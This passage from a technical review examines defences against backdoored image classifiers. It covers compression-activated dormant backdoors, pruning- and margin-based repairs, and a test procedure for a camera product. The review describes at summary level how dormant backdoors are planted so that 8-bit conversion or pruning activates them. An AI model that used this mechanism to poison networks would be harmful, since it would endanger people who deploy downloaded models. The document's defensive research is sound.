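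The cleaning step weakens the largest components, while the compression step deletes the smallest. Adjusting the network on artificial images without step 3 left an attack success rate of 79% to nearly 100% in four attacks. Using step 3 without that adjustment reduced the rate to between 1.5% and 14%. Phan, Xiao and colleagues don't report the effect of compression alone.

They tested different compression rates only on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10. The figures below are averages over eight attacks.

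| Version | Weights | Clean accuracy | ASR | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.17 million | 93.8% | 95.5% | 0.201 ms |
| Half the weights | 5.58 million | 92.3% | 2.8% | 0.143 ms |
| A third | 3.72 million | 91.9% | 2.4% | 0.125 ms |
| A quarter | 2.78 million | 91.2% | 2.1% | 0.110 ms |

Even the smallest version has almost nine times as many weights as the compact ResNet-18, so the results don't show whether the method would work on a network already that small.

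Phan, Xiao and colleagues also cleaned three other designs but don't give a compression rate for them. The following results are for CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy first and ASR second.

| Network | White square, before | White square, after | Image-specific triggers, before | Image-specific triggers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 90.1 / 97.9 | 89.3 / 0.9 | 91.7 / 87.0 | 89.5 / 1.0 |
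| VGG-19 | 89.7 / 95.8 | 89.2 / 3.1 | 89.0 / 82.4 | 89.0 / 1.3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 89.6 / 86.3 | 87.1 / 1.1 | 89.5 / 82.4 | 88.9 / 1.4 |

MobileNetV2 lost at most 2.5 points of accuracy, far less than it lost in Chai and Chen's repairs with ten clean images. The attacks and training differed between the two experiments, but weakening components may suit lightweight networks better than deleting whole filters.

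The team criticises earlier pruning defences for deleting too few neurons to save much computation. When they made ANP, the method that deletes sensitive filters, remove half of ResNet-18's weights, accuracy fell to about 10% in most attacks, no better than guessing. The criticism about savings is fair, but ANP wasn't meant to delete half a network. An owner could use it to remove about 5% of the filters and then compress the result with a standard method, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

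### Backdoors that work only after compression

A network with a dormant backdoor classifies triggered images correctly until it is compressed, after which the trigger makes it choose the attacker's class. Hong, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this on CIFAR-10 in *Qu-ANTI-zation*, where the attack success rate was 9 to 29% at full precision and 96 to 100% at 4 bits.

Evans and Tanner (2026) showed in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* that low-rank compression can have the same effect. They compressed only the final layer, keeping eight of its ten components. The ASR on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs, rose as follows.

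| Network | ASR before compression | ASR after compression |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 10.1% | 96.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 10.0% | 98.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 10.3% | 98.1% |

In ResNet-18, this compression reduces the number of weights by fewer than 1,000 out of 11 million, so light compression is not necessarily safer than heavy. Clean & Compact also deletes weak components, but from convolutional layers. Phan, Xiao and colleagues don't report testing it against dormant backdoors.

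Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026) explain in *Quantization as a Malicious Task* why most checks on the full network miss a backdoor that compression activates. The checks look for unusual activations, neurons or triggers, but the trigger does nothing unusual before compression. The attacker has to control training, so these attacks mainly threaten people who download a trained network.

For a single image, Evans and Tanner give a condition that any change of class must satisfy:

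γ ≤ √2 · L · ‖Δθ‖

Here γ is the lead of the correct class's score over the next highest, ‖Δθ‖ is the size of the total change to the weights, and L measures how quickly the scores can change with the weights. If the right-hand side is smaller than γ, compression cannot change the prediction. In one test on a ResNet-18 with a dormant backdoor, γ was 2.55. Pruning 10% of the weights gave a right-hand side of 1.61, so the prediction could not change. At 11% the right-hand side rose to 5.40, which no longer ruled out a change, but the prediction did not change until 17%.

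This result has limited use for a defender because it covers only one image and depends on an estimate of L. The defender would also need to check images with the trigger on them, but doesn't know the trigger.

Yang, Tsai and Yu propose a defence called QVec for networks that will be quantized. It calculates the change that rounding makes to the weights, δ = Q(W) − W, where W is the original weights and Q(W) the rounded ones, and then rounds W − αδ instead of W. In the earlier example, 0.0237 rounds to 0.02, so δ is −0.0037. With α = 1, the corrected weight is 0.0274, which rounds to 0.03. Weights far enough from a permitted value therefore round the other way, so the compressed network differs from the one the attacker prepared for.

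The reported attack success rate (ASR) is near zero on ResNet-18, VGG-13 and MobileNetV2. However, α is chosen to give the lowest ASR among the values that keep accuracy high, and a real defender can't measure the ASR without the trigger.

### Logit Margin Repulsion

Logit Margin Repulsion (LMR) is meant to remove both ordinary and dormant backdoors. The first step is to look for the target class by training the network to misclassify clean images until its accuracy is close to chance, then seeing which class it favours. In *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that this identified the right class in every test.

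Next, they train the backdoored network on clean images to keep its score for the suspected class low. Let z_k be the network's score for class k, y the correct class and c the suspected target. The loss has three terms:

- L₁ is the usual classification loss, but only for images whose correct class is not c.
- L₂ = max(0, z_c − max over j ≠ c of z_j + 3), also only for images outside class c. It penalises the network unless the best other class leads c by at least 3.
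- L₃ = max(0, max over j ≠ y of z_j − z_y + 0.5). It penalises the network unless the correct class leads every other class by at least 0.5.

The total loss is L₁ + L₂ + 0.25 L₃. Suppose "truck" is the suspected target class, and a photograph of a car scores 9 for "car" and 7.5 for "truck", with all other classes lower. L₂ is then 7.5 − 9 + 3 = 1.5, so training pushes the two scores further apart. L₃ is 0 because the car's lead is already more than 0.5.

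LMR then cuts the final-layer inputs whose weights for class c changed most during this training. Afterwards, a little ordinary training restores accuracy on genuine members of class c.

The larger lead may explain why LMR can work on a backdoor that is still dormant. In Evans and Tanner's condition, a larger lead γ means compression has to change the weights more before it can change the network's answer. But LMR enforces the lead only on clean images, so the condition doesn't guarantee that images containing the trigger are safe.

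The main tests used 1% of the clean data. The paper describes this both as a share of the training set and as a share of the test set, which for CIFAR-10 would mean 500 or 100 images. In a separate test with two ordinary backdoors, ten images were enough to reduce the attack success rate to about 0.5%.

Yang, Xu and colleagues ran every defence on the full ResNet-18. For dormant backdoors, they then compressed the repaired network and measured the ASR.

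| Defence | Ordinary backdoors, average of nine | Activated by 8-bit storage | Activated by pruning half the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 99.7% | 99.99% |
| Fine-pruning | 24.6% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| EFRAP, designed for quantization | 89.4% | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| MNP, another pruning method | 3.4% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| LMR | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

LMR did best overall, and it lowered average clean accuracy by only half a percentage point on the ordinary backdoors. MNP reduced the attack success rate below 5% on both ordinary and dormant backdoors in the table, so the paper's claim that existing defences for ordinary backdoors can't handle dormant ones is too strong. However, MNP was less accurate than LMR, averaging 85% after compression across three dormant attacks, compared with 89%.

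LMR also reduced the ASR of two backdoors activated by 8-bit storage in MobileNetV2, from 92.5% and 99.4% to below 0.6%. Accuracy again fell by less than a percentage point. But the method assumes a single target class, so an attack that sends different classes to different targets might survive it.

### Testing the compressed network as well

In Yang, Xu and colleagues' pruning attack, the trigger worked on 0.4% of images before compression and 99.99% afterwards. A defender who tested only the full network, even with the real trigger, would have concluded that it was safe. Both the full and compressed networks therefore need testing, and a pass for an 8-bit version doesn't show that a 4-bit or pruned version of the same network is safe.

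The full network is still worth testing because some detectors don't work properly at low precision. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) points out that designers usually build detectors for 32-bit networks. One detector that Ma and colleagues tried learns from the network's continuous class scores, which 8-bit storage turns into whole numbers from −128 to 127. If that detector raises no alarm on an 8-bit network, the result is poor evidence that the network is clean.

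The same precaution applies to networks that are small by design, since developers often quantize those too. Evans and Tanner planted a dormant backdoor in MobileNetV2. Its attack success rate rose from 11% at full precision to 86% at 8 bits, while clean accuracy stayed at about 92%.

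## How should a defence be chosen and tested before deployment?

The choice of defence depends first on what the defender has access to. A defender who holds the training data can filter it using any network, while one who has only a trained network must repair or replace it. Both should test the defence on the exact network they plan to deploy, because published tests rarely include compact networks and their results often fail to carry over even from one large network to another.

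### What published tests cover

Most of the 183 papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed in November 2025 tested a defence on one to three types of network, most often a ResNet. By their count, 73% relied on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, and only about 5% reported how long the defence took to run.

To find out how well defences carry over, they ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, covering 16 defences and five attacks on ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. None of these four models is built for small devices. The smallest, DenseNet-121, has about 8 million weights, roughly 25 times as many as the compact version of ResNet-18.

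The table shows five of the defences on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with 500 training images each. Neural attention distillation (NAD) trains a backdoored network to imitate a copy of itself that the defender has trained further on clean images. Metasift tries to pick out a clean subset of the training data. *Trap and Replace* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2022) proposes retraining the end of the network on clean images. The figures are averages over networks and attacks. Some runs failed or ran out of time, so the rows may not cover exactly the same cases.

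| Defence | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, 1% poisoned | ASR, 1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 69.1% | 57.9% | 63.5% |
| NAD | 68.3% | 64.5% | 33.2% |
| Trap and Replace | 55.3% | 55.2% | 18.1% |
| I-BAU | 39.6% | 40.2% | 24.6% |
| Metasift | 12.6% | 12.3% | 22.7% |

With no attack and no defence, clean accuracy averaged 79.9% over the four networks. Every defence in the table therefore lowered that average by at least ten points even when there was no backdoor to remove. Abad and colleagues used each method's default settings, which they think probably made several defences look worse than they are.

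Abad and colleagues conclude that spectral signatures often preserves accuracy but leaves the backdoor working. Much of this failure is due to the dataset. If an attack has one target class, poisoning 1% of CIFAR-100 adds 500 poisoned images to a class that has only 500 clean ones, and the filter fails when the two groups are the same size, as in Tamang's test. When Abad and colleagues poisoned only 0.5% of the dataset, the average attack success rate (ASR) after filtering was 41%. When they poisoned 20%, which would make about 95% of the target class poisoned, the average ASR was 95%.

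Other results did depend on the network. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace reduced the ASR to about 7% for DenseNet-121 but only to about 51% for the transformer. On handwritten digits, many defences kept accuracy high for the three convolutional networks but lost much of it for the transformer. Metasift, which greatly reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100, was the only defence that worked on the full ImageNet dataset, with an ASR of at most 1% and a clean accuracy of roughly 66 to 80% on all four networks.

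Some of the attacks were weak even before any defence was applied. On CIFAR-100, the blended-picture attack had an average ASR of 99% on the transformer but 37% on VGG-19. Chance also affected the results. When Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment ten times on ResNet-18, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR varied widely for more than half of the defences.

### What a defence costs when there is no backdoor

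Researchers usually report a defence's cost as the clean accuracy that a backdoored network loses. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, point out that this figure can't separate the cost of removing a backdoor from the damage the defence would do to any network. They add a control, a twin network trained in the same way and with the same random seed but without the poison, and run the identical defence on it:

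- reported cost = accuracy of the backdoored network − its accuracy after the defence
- tare = accuracy of the twin − its accuracy after the defence

The software they used, BackdoorBench, does not run without poisoned images, so their twins usually had ten out of 50,000. They kept a twin only if its attack success rate (ASR) was below 5%.

The following figures are losses of clean accuracy in percentage points, averaged over eleven seeds. The network was a ResNet-18 variant trained on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets trigger in 10% of the images.

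| Defence | Reported cost | Tare |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on clean images | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 |

Fine-pruning seems to raise a backdoored network's accuracy slightly, but it lowers a clean network's by about a percentage point. SAU lowers a clean network's accuracy by almost twice as much as a backdoored one's, partly because poisoning had already reduced accuracy from 93.7% to 91.6%, so the backdoored network had less to lose. Xu and colleagues don't subtract the clean network's loss from the reported loss to get a "true" loss from removing the backdoor, because they found that the result depends on why the two networks started at different accuracies.

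The tare matters to an owner because most suspect networks may be clean. If a network has a backdoor with probability p, the expected cost of running a defence on it is

(1 − p) × tare + p × reported cost.

With SAU and a 5% chance of a backdoor, this is 0.95 × 2.70 + 0.05 × 1.39 ≈ 2.6 points, not the 1.4 a conventional results table would show.

The reported loss of accuracy also depends on how well the network was trained beforehand. Training normally ends with a phase at a lower learning rate (smaller adjustments to the weights), which usually raises accuracy. BackdoorBench's settings for WaNet, an attack that slightly warps images, schedule the first reduction for the moment training ends, so it never happens. Further training then raised the clean twin's accuracy by 2.0 points. This gain came from completing the original training, but it could be mistaken for a benefit of the defence.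 When Xu and colleagues corrected the schedule, the average effect of three defences on the twin changed from a gain of 1.8 points to a loss of 0.8.

### Clean data and small details of implementation

The amount of clean data can affect the measured accuracy loss from a defence more than the choice of defence does. Xu and colleagues ran fine-pruning on ResNet-18 networks that had no backdoor, deleting 30% of the filters in most layers. Accuracy fell by 3.8 points when they used 1% of the training data for recovery and by 0.3 points when they used all of it. A defender who has 500 clean images therefore can't rely on an accuracy loss that somebody else measured with 5,000.

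Small implementation details can determine whether a defence works. Xu and colleagues trained fourteen backdoored ResNet-18 networks with an ASR of 96 to 97%, then trained them further on clean images for ten passes through the data. Only the learning rate differed between the rows below.

| Learning rate | Mean ASR afterwards | Runs with an ASR of 5% or less |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85.6% | 0 of 14 |
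| 0.02 | 61.3% | 1 of 14 |
| 0.05 | 1.8% | 14 of 14 |

The lowest rate can work if the further training lasts longer. With 100 passes at 0.01, BackdoorBench's version of the defence left an average ASR of 1.5%. But the same settings left 37% on networks that Xu and colleagues had trained with their own software. The attack and the amount of clean data were the same, so they suspected that the difference came from how the original networks had been trained. BackdoorBench trains these networks for 100 passes at a learning rate of 0.01, while Xu and colleagues had used 40 passes at 0.1. After they switched to BackdoorBench's full recipe, further training cut the ASR to 2%. When they changed only the learning rate, the defence succeeded in one run out of three.

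A repair that works on a test network could fail on a downloaded one with exactly the same layers if the two were trained differently. This is a serious problem for anyone who downloads a network, because the supplier may not disclose the training recipe.

None of these experiments used a compact network. Xu and colleagues also found that testing a defence on a clean network of a different design gave only a rough estimate of how much the defence harms performance, so a defender can't use the baseline measured on ResNet-18 for a network a thirtieth of its size.

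### Filtering with one network and shipping another

A defender who controls training can filter the training data with one network and deploy another. Xiang and colleagues noted this option but did not test it, and on MobileNetV2 they did not retrain.

Defenders should in principle be able to filter training data with a network of a different width from the one they deploy, because a filter's output is a list of images to remove, which doesn't depend on what they train next. A defender deploying a compact network could run spectral signatures or activation clustering on a wide network and then discard it. One deploying a wide network could run cluster impurity on a compact network.

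If one network filters the data and another is deployed, the defender must set any threshold using clean networks of the filtering network's design. Only training the deployed network on the filtered data and measuring its ASR can show whether the backdoor is gone.

A defender who has some clean images as well as the suspect training set can also change how the network learns. Trap and Replace does this in two stages.

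1. Split the network into a stem, which holds most of the weights, and a small classification head. Train both on the suspect data, and also train the stem to supply a second head with enough information to redraw the original image. This should encourage the stem to keep general visual features, so that the backdoor settles mostly in the classification head.
2. Discard both heads and freeze the stem. Train a new classification head from random weights on the clean images alone.

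Wang and colleagues tested this defence on CIFAR-10 and road signs with a 16-layer network, and reported lower attack success rates than earlier defences across ten attacks. By calculation, the network has only about 0.17 million weights, half as many as the compact ResNet-18. Few other defences have been tested by their inventors on a network this small. But the head in their experiments had two convolutional layers and a final classification layer. If these are the last layers of the network, they hold about 40% of its weights, which is a lot to learn from a small clean dataset.

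None of this is open to someone who receives only a trained network, because there are no training images to filter.

### A test procedure

Both defenders can measure how the defence handles backdoors they plant themselves, but they can't measure the real attack's success because neither knows the real trigger.

1. Write down the network design, training recipe and compression settings of the product, along with the ASR and loss of accuracy that would count as a pass.
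2. Train clean networks of the design that the defence will examine, and use them to set any detection threshold.
3. Plant known backdoors in the design that will ship. Use several kinds of trigger, more than one poisoning rate, and at least five random seeds for each.
4. Measure the ASR without a defence. If an attack doesn't work, poison more images or replace it.
5. Run the defence as it would run in production, without telling it the trigger or target class. For a filter, record the TPR and FPR. For every defence, record the ASR and clean accuracy afterwards, including accuracy on the target class alone.
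6. Run the same defence on never-poisoned twins.
7. Compress the resulting networks with the production settings and measure the ASR and clean accuracy again.

The number of clean networks in step 2 determines how far the defender can trust the threshold. If the threshold is the highest score among n clean networks, the next clean network has a 1 in n + 1 chance of exceeding it. Xiang and colleagues set the threshold for activation clustering from six networks of each design, which implies a false alarm on about one clean network in seven. Reducing that to one in twenty takes 19 networks. Compact networks are quick to train, so training that many is easier for a small product than for a large one.

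Step 4 guards against crediting a defence when the attack itself failed. In three of Xu and colleagues' eleven WaNet runs, the ASR before any defence was only 37, 64 and 75%, compared with at least 94% in the other eight. Clean accuracy looked normal in all eleven. Xu and colleagues excluded runs with an ASR below 90%, which is a reasonable cut-off here too, but the defender should record how many runs fell short. If a compact network resists a trigger at every realistic poisoning rate, that is a strength of the network and not evidence that the defence works.

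Testing a defence with five seeds may reveal that it is unreliable, but passing all five runs doesn't prove that it is reliable. If a defence passes all n runs against an attack, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence. This upper bound is 45% after five runs and 26% after ten, and it takes 59 runs without a failure to bring it below 5%.

The trigger planted for the final test must not influence the defence's settings. BackdoorBench chooses how many filters ANP deletes by looking at the ASR on test images, which a defender cannot measure without knowing the trigger. When Xu and colleagues used a rule that ignored the ASR, ANP's tare rose from 2.5 points to 6.4. A defender can tune a defence on one group of planted triggers and then test it on another.

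The test has to measure clean accuracy as well as attack success rate (ASR), because a ruined network also has a low ASR. In an early version of Xu and colleagues' tests, ANP left some networks with 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is no better than guessing, yet they passed the ASR check as successful repairs.

The never-poisoned twins can be some of the clean networks from step 2, provided they share the training recipe. Matching seeds exactly matters little for defences that give steady results. Using a different clean network changed the estimate by 0.1 to 0.7 points on average for further training, NAD, fine-pruning and SAU. The average error was at least 1.6 points for I-BAU, ANP and Neural Cleanse, so the defender should average over several twins for these defences.

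Step 7 needs the same control, because compression alone can lower accuracy. Xu and colleagues deleted 60% of the filters from a clean ResNet-18 and retrained it. Its accuracy fell by 28 points when they retrained it on 1% of the training data, and by about 1 point when they used all of it. Without a clean model for comparison, a defender might blame the backdoor defence for this loss.

### Example: a camera, with the training data

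Suppose a company makes a battery-powered camera that sorts photographs into CIFAR-10's ten classes. It plans to ship the compact ResNet-18 with 8-bit weights, which take up about 0.3 megabytes. It has gathered 50,000 training images from public sources and can't vouch for any of them.

The trigger search is a natural first candidate because it stopped all eighteen attacks on the compact network in the 2020 comparison and doesn't need a new threshold for each design. However, it removed too many clean images in that comparison. The company could instead use the search only to identify the target class, then clean that class by running spectral signatures on a wide ResNet-18. The company could also remove every image that either method flags.

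Xiang and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of two methods against two attacks that disguise 500 cars as trucks. The last row, calculated from the other two, shows the worst case for removing everything either method flags.

| Method | Chessboard: poisoned images left | Chessboard: real trucks lost | Small cross: poisoned images left | Small cross: real trucks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
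| Trigger search on the compact network | 32 | 1,045 | 45 | 530 |
| Spectral signatures on the wide network | 9 | 509 | 251 | 751 |
| Everything that either flags | at most 9 | at most 1,554 | at most 45 | at most 1,281 |

Spectral signatures works better against the chessboard trigger on both measures, but it misses half the images poisoned with the small cross. Removing every image that either method flags protects against both triggers, but it also discards up to 31% of the real truck images. The company can probably accept that loss with 5,000 images per class, but it might not be able to with 300.

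A person could recover many of the lost trucks by looking through the flagged images, because a car labelled "truck" is obvious even though the chessboard is too faint to see. In this attack, the search on the compact network flagged about 1,500 images, few enough to check by hand. Checking by hand wouldn't work against an attack that keeps the correct labels.

For the rehearsal, the company needs images it trusts, such as photographs its own staff took. If it has none, it can plant backdoors in the suspect dataset instead. The TPR for the planted images is still meaningful, but any real poison in the data would distort the FPR and the detection threshold.

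The test might plant six triggers with five seeds each, giving 30 poisoned training sets, and add 19 clean training runs, five of which also serve as twins. The triggers should include a faint texture, a small patch, a warp, one whose poisoned images keep their correct labels, and one that varies between images. At the speeds Xiang and colleagues measured, training 49 wide networks would take about 42 hours, and the trigger searches would add at most 38 hours. Training the compact networks would take additional time, and testing more poisoning rates would multiply the total.

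After each rehearsal, the company trains the compact ResNet-18 on the remaining images, converts it to 8 bits, and measures the ASR and the accuracy on each class. If the method passes, the company applies it unchanged to the real training data. Dormant backdoors are less of a concern here because the company does its own training, so the 8-bit test mainly checks that conversion hasn't undone the defence or damaged accuracy.

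### Example: the same camera, without the training data

Now suppose the company buys the finished compact network from a supplier and has 500 clean images of its own. If it can get a similar network from a source it trusts, replacing the suspect one is safer than repairing it. A company without the means to train networks can't rehearse a repair, so it has to rely on published tests of other networks.

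If the company can train networks, it should build stand-ins with the supplier's exact design, using public images for the same task, and plant known backdoors in some of them while leaving others clean. Whether a repair works can depend on the original training recipe, so the company should train the stand-ins with at least two recipes, such as a short run with a high learning rate and a long run with a low one. A repair that succeeds with only one recipe isn't safe to use on a network whose recipe is unknown.

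AWM and I-BAU are reasonable repairs to try first, since they reduced the small VGG's accuracy much less than ANP did. The company should also try further training on its clean images at several learning rates, because this is simple and can leave a clean network's accuracy almost unchanged.

The accuracy that a network without a backdoor loses in repair (the tare) affects whether the company should repair at all. Suppose it buys many networks and thinks that 1 in 20 has a backdoor. Using the ResNet-18 figures for I-BAU as an illustration, repairing every network would lower accuracy by an average of 0.95 × 5.70 + 0.05 × 3.85 ≈ 5.6 points, and nearly all of that loss would come from networks without a backdoor. Running a detector first and repairing only the networks it flags would avoid most of this loss, but any backdoor the detector missed would go into the product. The company should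 therefore test the detector and repair together in its rehearsal.

The compression test matters more in this case because the supplier controlled training and could have planted a dormant backdoor. At least one of the company's stand-ins should contain a backdoor of this kind. The company should ask for the full-precision weights, repair those, convert them with its own production software, and test the 8-bit result. If the supplier will provide only an 8-bit file, repairs that depend on many small adjustments to the weights may not work, which is another reason to look for a replacement.

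The company can measure clean accuracy on the supplier's own network before and after the repair, but not the ASR of a trigger it has never seen, so its confidence that the repair worked comes entirely from the stand-ins.

### Triggers that nobody tested

Passing this procedure can't show that a defence will stop a trigger outside the test, because the limits on failure rates above apply only to repeated runs of the same planted attacks. For example, 59 successes against a chessboard trigger don't show how the defence would handle a glasses trigger.

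Adding harder triggers to the tests helps, but a defence that works against a hard trigger may still fail against an easy one. Incompatibility clustering, one of the defences that Abad and colleagues tested, left an average ASR of 93.8% on CIFAR-100 against BadNets, the oldest and simplest of their attacks. In a separate test, three trigger-detection methods found successful BadNets backdoors but missed those from Narcissus, a newer attack that keeps the correct labels.

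An attacker may also know which defence the owner uses and design a trigger to defeat it. Only about 58% of the papers in the 2025 review considered such an attacker. The owner can explain exactly how the defence works to colleagues who didn't choose it, and ask them to try to break it. Even if they fail, a more inventive attacker might succeed.
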